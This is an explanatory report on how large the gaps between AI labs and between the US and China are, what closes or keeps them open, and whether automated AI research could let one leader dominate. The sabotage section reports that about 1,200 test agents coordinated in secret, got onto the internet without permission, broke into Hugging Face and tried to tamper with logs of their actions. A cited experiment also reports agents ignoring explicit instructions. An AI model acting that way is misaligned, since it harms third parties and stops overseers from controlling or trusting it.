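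OpenAI's next big advance was the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek's R1 matched the early versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, but scored below the full o1 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March 2025, according to Epoch, and 16 days later OpenAI retook the lead with o3.

The 2026 figures depend partly on when Moonshot, a Chinese company, published its weights. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to users on July 16. The weights became available to download 11 days later. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 27, at most 56 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. By December 3 the same Kimi model was 93 days behind, because a follower's lag grows daily until it releases something better. To avoid these jumps, scaling01,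 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth trend to each side's scores and compare the trends.

### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and nearly all the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between Chinese and American models is almost the same as the gap between open and closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and always by at least four. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed it in January 2026.

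Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the previous period. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the record-holder in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

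That test is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so that gap implies a lag of nearly seven months.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them more heavily to the public tests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to a new set of tests, most of them at least partly private, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from three points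 to 12. The 12-point figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open before anyone could download it. The best model with published weights was 26 points behind.

The smallest estimates come from Stanford University's AI Index. Its 2025 edition showed the gap between American and Chinese models falling from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this edition as evidence that leads disappear within months. The 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). These percentages are hard to convert into time. On Epoch's index, an eight-point gap is only about 5 percent of the leader's score but represents four to seven months of work.

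#### Hacking

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign that an American lead can shrink quickly.

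Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the top American models in tests by the British and American governments, published on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known security flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

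In August, the British institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. Amodei's lower figure was therefore about right.

A model six months behind the best can still be used to do a lot of harm. Software developers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model it rated best at hacking, could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A country defending its networks may need the best model, but an attacker can succeed with a weaker one if its targets are slow to update.

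### Ties among the leading labs

The top American labs are much closer to one another than to the open-weight developers. Between February and mid-April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released five models that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch's index. That range represents about five weeks of progress, and the uncertainty in each score is several times larger. A more expensive version of GPT-5.4, one of the five models, reached 157.7.

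In October, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57, and the best Google model it tested at 50. Five companies each had a model that came first on at least one of the nine tests, including Moonshot, whose model led a test of work in a computer terminal.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tied on two discoveries. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and dated its model's discovery of the core method to October 16. In early December, the two companies jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

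#### What a tie implies

Ties like these are unlikely if one lab is far ahead. Suppose a lab takes two months on average to solve a problem once its models are good enough, with the same chance of success each day, as in the simplest patent race. If one lab's models became good enough a year before the other's, the chance that the first lab would still not have solved the problem when the second lab's models became good enough is about 0.25 percent. With a head start of one month, the chance is about 61 percent.

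This assumes that both labs were trying. A lab with far better models could have ignored the problem for a year and then happened to take it up when its rival did. One lab may also have heard that the other had succeeded and so learned that the problem was worth attempting. As with Merton's multiple discoveries, nobody lists the results that only one lab has.

The announcement dates are weaker evidence than they look. When one lab publishes, the other has a good reason to publish whatever it has, and labs that issue a joint statement have planned to announce at the same time. Anthropic's October 16 date is more useful because it refers to the discovery itself. But it shows only that Anthropic was at most ten days behind OpenAI's release, and OpenAI may have had its result for some time before releasing it.

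Still, the ties are valuable evidence because both companies made the discoveries with unreleased models, which public benchmarks don't cover. They make it less likely that either company has a long secret lead over the other, but they don't show how far Google or the Chinese labs are behind.

### What closes gaps

Once a lab publishes a method, anyone can use it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first. Even without full details, rivals learn that a result is possible, as every government learned about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although little information about it was public.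 After OpenAI released o1, several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with much less computing power.

Researchers also take what they know to new employers. But Epoch AI points out that they move both to and from the leading labs, which can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leading labs can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their model weights.

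Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers much more than leaders. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and distillation can work with far fewer. DeepSeek trained other models on R1's outputs. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 72 percent, the largest of these models 62 percent and the smallest 34 percent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

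Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that distillation played only a small part in Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that the lab succeeded mainly by doing the ordinary work of training well. Even if that is true of Kimi K3, it may not be true of Chinese labs in general.

#### Why a tenfold advantage buys so little time

The computing power needed to reach a given level falls every year as methods improve, so a follower can eventually afford what the leader did earlier. If the leader had *k* times as much computing power as the follower when it reached that level, the requirement falls by a factor of *g* a year, and the follower's own computing power grows by a factor of *c* a year, then the follower arrives after

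ln(*k*) / ln(*gc*) years.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's computing power, the computing power needed to reach a given level falls by two-thirds each year, and the follower's computing power quadruples each year. The follower reaches the leader's old level in about 11 months. If distillation also cuts the follower's needs by two-thirds, the lag falls to about six months. The growth rates are only illustrative, but the result is close to the lags that Epoch AI measured. The lag before distillation is proportional to the logarithm of *k*, so raising the leader's advantage from tenfold to 100-fold only doubles that lag.

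Models also get cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points below Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's tests and cost $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5.

### What keeps gaps open

Followers stay behind mainly because they lack computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese lab, combined. Labs use most of their computing power for experiments, and followers still have to run many of their own. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they couldn't learn everything they needed by copying. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to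 train a model with it.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the difference between two of the largest data centres in the world. They used satellite images of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to count and measure the cooling equipment on the roofs. From the amount of heat this equipment could remove, they calculated that the four buildings with dense cooling could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Using Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the three buildings already running held about 113,000 chips, equal in performance to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

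That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The figure is very uncertain, and Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger implies anything from about 3 to 12 percent. But Horinger is probably one of the biggest sites in China, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia across all its chips.

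Chinese labs have kept up partly by using American chips and models. The United States has moved to stop this, according to reporting by The Information that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Moonshot accessed most of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and they were vital for training Kimi K3. Since November 19, data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, have needed an American licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, although existing sites have 90 days to get one. Anthropic and OpenAI have also policed distillation more aggressively since September, and Chinese researchers believe the companies give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

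DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that losing access to distillation completely could widen the gap from a range of three to six months to nine months. The calculation above shows a similar change, from six months to 11. The researchers' estimate is second-hand and came from internal discussions, but they should know how much their work depends on American models.

Some Chinese developers are already adapting. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks, it became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there depends on price as well as quality, so this is better evidence that a useful model can be trained on Chinese chips than that a leading one can.

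Among the richest labs, computing power predicts model quality less well. At the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked Anthropic last of five American labs in both computing power and data but first in model quality. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI both had more computing power than OpenAI but worse models. FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year, and on December 3 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison.

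#### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All these lags are between models that outsiders can test. A lab may keep its best model private because it is dangerous, it is too expensive to offer to customers, or rivals would learn from it. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low for this reason. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician in its database but gives it no score because too few results are public.

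Followers have private models too, so release dates misstate a lead only by the difference in how long each lab keeps its models private. If the leader keeps its best model private for four months and the follower keeps its own for one, the true lead is three months longer than the gap between their release dates. Withholding a model also stops rivals from distilling it, which could make a hidden lead last longer than a public one. A lab that releases its models slowly looks the same in the public record as a lab that is behind.

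### Customers and revenue

OpenAI began with a large advantage among ordinary users because ChatGPT came first, and the company looked unbeatable until the autumn of 2025. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes what happened next. Google's Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's, and Google took some of OpenAI's consumer market. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool, Claude Code, became popular. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and quickly narrowed Anthropic's lead in coding. The following week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and revenue.

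OpenAI's first-mover advantage therefore lasted about three years, compared with five for the typical post-war pioneer in Golder and Tellis's study. Coming first did not hurt OpenAI, which is still one of the three leading companies, but it did not keep competitors out.

Anthropic reached $30 billion in annualised revenue, its target for the end of 2026, eight months early. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure had passed $65 billion by August. Annualised revenue projects a company's current rate of earning over a full year, so it can fall as quickly as it rises. Several business customers told Axios they avoid long commitments to one model so they can switch. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, now sells access to OpenAI's models too, and several Wall Street banks want to offer their staff a choice of models.

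Matching the leader's benchmark scores doesn't always bring a rival customers. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different, because these models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, copying a leader's product has taken longer than matching its benchmark scores, but the gap is shrinking.

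#### Who needs the best model

Jason Furman thinks being first will matter for national security and for certain kinds of advanced research. In his interview with Sweet, he suggests that the labs may be racing for "a smaller and smaller segment that needs the very best", while everyone else gets by with much less. He adds that leading raises a company's stock-market value, which makes its owners rich whether or not customers need the extra quality.

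Prices partly support this. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. But Anthropic's sales grew very fast while it charged some of the highest prices. Its Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task in October, the most of the ten leading models. Businesses that use AI to write software seem willing to pay a lot for a model that makes fewer mistakes, probably because finding and fixing a mistake costs more than the model does. So more customers need the best model than Furman's comparison with racing drivers suggests, at least for now.

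### The case for eventual concentration

Frontier AI could still end up like advanced chipmaking. Gul counts only three companies competing for the frontier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build models. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the Stanford index's latest figures, and Epoch AI expects single data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the cost of keeping up grows faster than revenue, some companies will have to drop out, as most of the leading chipmakers did.

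Spillovers may also shrink. The leading labs can withhold their strongest models, stop rivals from training on the ones they sell and publish less about their methods. Governments can restrict access to chips. Developers of open-weight models can close them, as Meta and Alibaba have considered. Each of these would lengthen the follower's lag, and several are already happening. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese labs is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may well grow.

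This is a good argument that the number of serious competitors will stay small, but a much weaker argument that only one will remain. Revenue has also grown very quickly so far, so rising costs have not yet forced out any of the three leaders. Large customers want more than one supplier. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be a bigger worry than the current upheaval, partly because government buyers need to compare prices. Export controls hold back Chinese labs but don't give Anthropic, OpenAI or Google an advantage over one another.

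To win nearly everything, one company would have to pull away from two rivals that have comparable resources and have usually matched it within weeks or months. Higher costs and better secrecy probably wouldn't be enough. AI that speeds up AI research might be, if it let the leading company improve its models faster than its rivals improved theirs.

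## Whether a lead in AI could feed on itself

Winning one of the earlier races usually did little to help the winner in the next. Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA, but Nirenberg, an outsider, was the first to read a word of the genetic code. Chipmaking is a partial exception, because profits and experience from one generation of chips help a company make the next. AI could be a much larger exception. If AI systems become good at AI research, the lab with the best system can use it to build one that is even better at research.

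In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. Such a lead seemed to require a very fast transition to advanced AI. But *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) summarises a 2019 argument by Daniel Kokotajlo that even gradual progress could produce one. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic once told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead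 for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collect these statements under the name "dominance doctrine". The argument behind them has four premises:

1. AI will greatly speed up AI research.
2. The leader will get this speed-up first.
3. The gains will not leak to rivals quickly.
4. The leader can turn the resulting gap into dominance.

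The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent.

### How AI research could accelerate

Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, and a lab has a fixed supply of chips. If the lab makes its software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of these systems to look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress accelerates only if the number of systems grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

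Economists describe this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, *r*. It is roughly the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and progress fades. When *r* is 1, the pace stays the same. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 21 percent less time than the last.

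Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past progress in AI software that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they acknowledge that the estimates use little data.

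#### Training time

If *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months. An infinite number of doublings would take only 29 months in total. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the pattern has to break at some point.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies one likely reason. An improved system can't help with research until somebody has built it, so each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord shows that if this time is fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a particular date. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, but in the example above, the fourth doubling takes three months and the tenth takes just over three weeks.

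Labs can shorten the loop by continuing to improve a model after its main training, which is much quicker than training a new one from scratch. Eth and Davidson also point out that training and experiments get faster as algorithms improve. Nobody knows how much either could shorten the loop.

#### Chips and data

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and these could run short even with millions of AI researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They may not have to grow that much, because researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones. How much experiments have to grow is probably the most important open question about the first premise, and labs have most of the evidence that could answer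 it.

A lack of data is less of an obstacle to automating AI research than to automating many other subjects. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. But an AI system can learn to program by writing code and checking whether it works, and it can test changes to training methods in much the same way. Finding out whether a drug works requires biologists to run experiments, which takes longer. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it is superhuman in fields that depend on slow experiments.

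### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1 percent in March, with people supervising only at a high level. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number is somewhat doubtful. The increase is much more certain, because Claude's share of the company's approved code also rose, from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

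Automating a quarter of the work goes much less than a quarter of the way toward an intelligence explosion. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would take 74 percent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest.

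In practice, AI also speeds up the share of the work that people still do. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by less, because their experiments still need chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic's estimate implies a far larger number. The disagreement matters because, if Redwood's figure is right, a doubling could be quite close.

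#### Open-ended research

AI systems improved from about 20 percent on one test of reproducing research in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They have also become better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

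Carrying out a whole research project is harder for AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only for a workshop. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which AI agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never really changed course. When they got negative feedback, they just added caveats to their findings. They also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on paper length.

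These examples are few, but they fit the rest of the evidence. AI now does much of the engineering, while people still do most of the choosing and inventing. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, adds that AI's successes in contributing to AI research are more likely to be reported than its failures.

#### Forecasts

If recent trends continue, AI could do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, according to tentative extrapolations cited by Chan and colleagues. They think even full automation of AI research within the next few years should be taken seriously.

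Such dates depend heavily on the pace of progress. According to Anthropic, METR found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. A three-month project takes one person about 500 hours, which is five doublings from 16. The Next Web reports that the length of task AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, five doublings would take about 20 months, while at the earlier pace of one every seven months, they would take almost three years. Both estimates assume that success on tests carries over to real research, which it doesn't always do.

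A general speed-up in AI would be only weak evidence that the feedback has begun. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the group's index of AI capabilities began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. AI was doing very little AI research then, so the rise of reasoning models is a more likely cause. To detect the feedback in such an index, researchers would have to separate its effect from the effects of new ideas and bigger computers.

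AI will probably speed up AI research substantially, since it has already begun to. An explosion that compresses years of progress into months is less certain, but none of the obstacles clearly rules it out.

### Who would get the speed-up first

Several companies are already using AI in their own work. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, including to train and evaluate future models. Google says it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. The best labs are also only weeks or months apart, as their near-simultaneous discoveries suggest. If full automation of AI research takes another year and the resulting acceleration takes a year and a half after that, two or three companies will probably go through it at about the same time.

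The company with the best model may not be able to run the most AI researchers, because the number depends on chips as well as software. If one lab's software is twice as efficient but a rival has twice as many chips, the two can run the same number. At the start of 2026, Anthropic had the best models but less computing power than any of its four main American rivals.

The premise is stronger for countries than for companies. The United States has the best models and far more computing power than China, and a tie between OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't help China. This is why people who take the argument seriously usually worry about a contest between governments, even though companies build the models.

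#### A constant lead and a growing gap

The gap can grow even if the rival doesn't slow down. Suppose that, in the example where *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, a follower takes the same path three months later.

| Months since the leader began | Leader's efficiency compared with follower's |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 times |
| 12 | 1.6 times |
| 24 | 4 times |
| 26 | 8 times |

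The follower is three months behind in every row, but each month contains more progress than the last. Ord says that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely for this reason, and it makes Kokotajlo's view easier to accept. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate.

The same example shows a weakness in the argument. If the leader runs into a limit, such as the time it takes to train a model, the follower reaches that limit three months later and the gap closes again. The leader has a large advantage only briefly and must use it before the gap closes.

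### Theft, imitation and sabotage

Followers in AI have mostly caught up by reading papers, hiring people and distilling better models. A lab that automates its research can block much of this by keeping its best model private. It also needs fewer people, so fewer could leave with what they know.

Theft is the quickest way around secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A thief who copied a model would get the results of years of work at once, whereas the spies at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union designs for a bomb it still had to build.

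But the thief would also need chips to run the stolen model. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies of the same AI researcher, so it would immediately begin falling behind again. The stolen model would also soon be out of date, since in the example above the leader's efficiency is doubling about once a month after two years. A rival would have to keep stealing new models, or steal enough of the methods to keep up by itself.

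A lab's own AI systems could become another source of leaks if the lab can't reliably contain them. In 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues cite the incident as an example of AI systems escaping their intended limits.

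#### Stopping the leader

A rival that can't catch up might try to slow the leader down. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt other countries to take or threaten preemptive action, an idea they borrow from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The largest data centres are easy to find on satellite pictures. A cyberattack could erase a six-month lead by delaying the leader by that long.

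But sabotage has to come at the right time. If it comes too early, the leader repairs the damage and improves its defences. If it comes too late, the leader's AI may be better at defending computers than the rival's is at attacking them. Bombing a data centre would avoid that problem but could start a war with a nuclear power. An opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails altogether because the winner's monopoly would last almost forever. But the piece assumes the monopoly would last, which is what the four premises are supposed to establish.

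Overall, automation probably makes gains leak more slowly than they do now. Whether they leak slowly enough for a lead to feed on itself depends on how quickly the leader can use them, and a few months of secrecy is much more plausible than a few years.

### From better AI to dominance

Even a very large lead in AI does not by itself give the leader power over anyone. To dominate another nuclear state, the leader would have to prevent it from retaliating. Aschenbrenner expected the military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", through means such as superhuman hacking, billions of drones and a missile defence with thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

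Rendall and colleagues describe similar fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile shield that stops every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, a country that fears for its submarines can build decoys or more missiles, which is much simpler than finding every real missile.

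A missile shield would have to be almost perfect. If 100 warheads survive a first strike and the shield has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only about 37 percent. At 95 percent, it is less than 1 percent. The leading country would need great confidence in an untested shield before risking its cities.

Factories would also have to build thousands of interceptors. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems that surpass people at everything may have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. Aschenbrenner's answer was an "industrial explosion" in which robots build more robot factories, but that is a further assumption, and it would take longer than a three-month lead allows. Hacking is the most plausible quick route because it needs no factories. An attack that disabled a rival's command systems without warning could work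 even if it left the rival's missiles untouched, although the attacker would have to be sure that no submarine captain had orders for what to do if those systems failed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning would allow complete domination. They also note that without a decisive advantage, losing is much less frightening, since other countries could resist the winner together and might catch up in time. The American nuclear monopoly supports their doubt, because it lasted four years without letting the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

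This is the weakest of the four premises, at least for a lead of months over a country with nuclear weapons. The premise is stronger for a lead over countries without nuclear weapons, and it would be much stronger for a lead of ten years. A smaller advantage can still be dangerous, because a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may be quick to fire in a crisis.

### A model of decisive economic advantage

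A leader in AI might win without a sudden breakthrough or a war, by growing so much faster than a rival that the rival became too poor to compete. Sytsma, at the research organisation RAND, calls this a decisive economic advantage, meaning an early economic lead that widens by itself until the rival can't catch up.

The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI that can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between the blocs:

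- *x*, the technology gap, compares how good their AI is.
- *z*, the deployment gap, compares how widely their economies use it.
- *h*, the hardware gap, compares how much computing capacity they have to run it.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

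The leader gets a head start in all three for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and the head start then fades. After that, feedback takes over. In simplified notation, the yearly changes are:

- change in *x* = *ax* + *b* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = *cx* − *dz*, minus a penalty if *z* is larger than *h*
- change in *h* = *ey* − *fh*

Here *y* is the gap in income. The term *b* reflects learning from use, since a bloc that uses more AI gets data and experience that improve its AI. The term *c* reflects that better AI is worth using more widely, and *e* that a richer bloc can buy more hardware. The terms *d* and *f* narrow the gaps between the blocs as the follower copies the leader's uses of AI and builds its own data centres.

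The most important term is *a*, whose sign depends on whether better AI helps the leader improve AI faster than knowledge leaks to the follower. If it does, *a* is positive and the technology gap feeds on itself. If knowledge leaks faster, *a* is negative and the gap shrinks.

#### The key term alone

Without the other terms, the technology gap after *t* years is its starting size multiplied by e^(*at*). Sytsma sets *a* to −0.15 a year in an example called "stable gap" and to +0.10 in one called "intelligence explosion". By this formula, the gap would halve every 4.6 years at the first rate and double every 6.9 years at the second.

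The gap is the logarithm of the leader's advantage, so doubling the gap squares the advantage. If *a* is 0.10 and the leader's AI starts out twice as good as the follower's, it is four times as good after 6.9 years, sixteen times as good after 13.9, and about 168 times as good after 20. If *a* is −0.15, only 0.25 lower, the same twofold advantage shrinks to 1.04 to 1 after 20 years.

#### Divergence without self-improving AI

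The gap can also grow when *a* is negative. If hardware isn't scarce, this happens when *b* × *c* is larger than |*a*| × *d*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* is −0.2 and *d* is 0.2, so |*a*| × *d* is 0.04. Both *b* and *c* are 0.9, so *b* × *c* is 0.81, and wider use improves the technology much faster than the follower can copy it.

This loop rarely lasts long, because a shortage of hardware soon limits the growth in AI use. The leader can then enter another loop by spending its extra income on computing capacity, which lets it use more AI, learn from that use and earn more. This resembles the advantage of the chipmaker with the most orders, but on the scale of a whole economy.

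#### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Half the runs assumed that investment adjusts quickly to new opportunities, and half assumed that it adjusts slowly. The ranges in the table cover both halves.

| Length of head start | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
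|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed how often the gaps closed. In the model, which is close to a winner-take-all race, whether a lead grows depends on the strength of the feedback, and the size of the lead affects only how soon the growth becomes extreme.

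The outcomes were also very uneven. In the runs in the middle column, the leader was only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years on average. To become a hundred times richer in that time, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster, which it could do while the follower grew at an ordinary rate.

Altogether, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap. In 1,942 of them, or 96 percent, *a* was positive. Of the other 82 runs, the hardware loop caused the gap in 80 and learning from use caused it in two.

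#### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew *a* from the range −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so *a* was positive in about 62 percent of the runs. In this model, a positive *a* makes the gaps grow whatever the other terms are. The choice of range therefore meant that the gaps could close in at most about 38 percent of the runs.

These results depend on the range chosen for *a*. If it ran from −0.30 to 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would be positive, and the gaps would close in about 40 to 47 percent of runs instead of 20 to 24, assuming that negative draws turned out as they did before.

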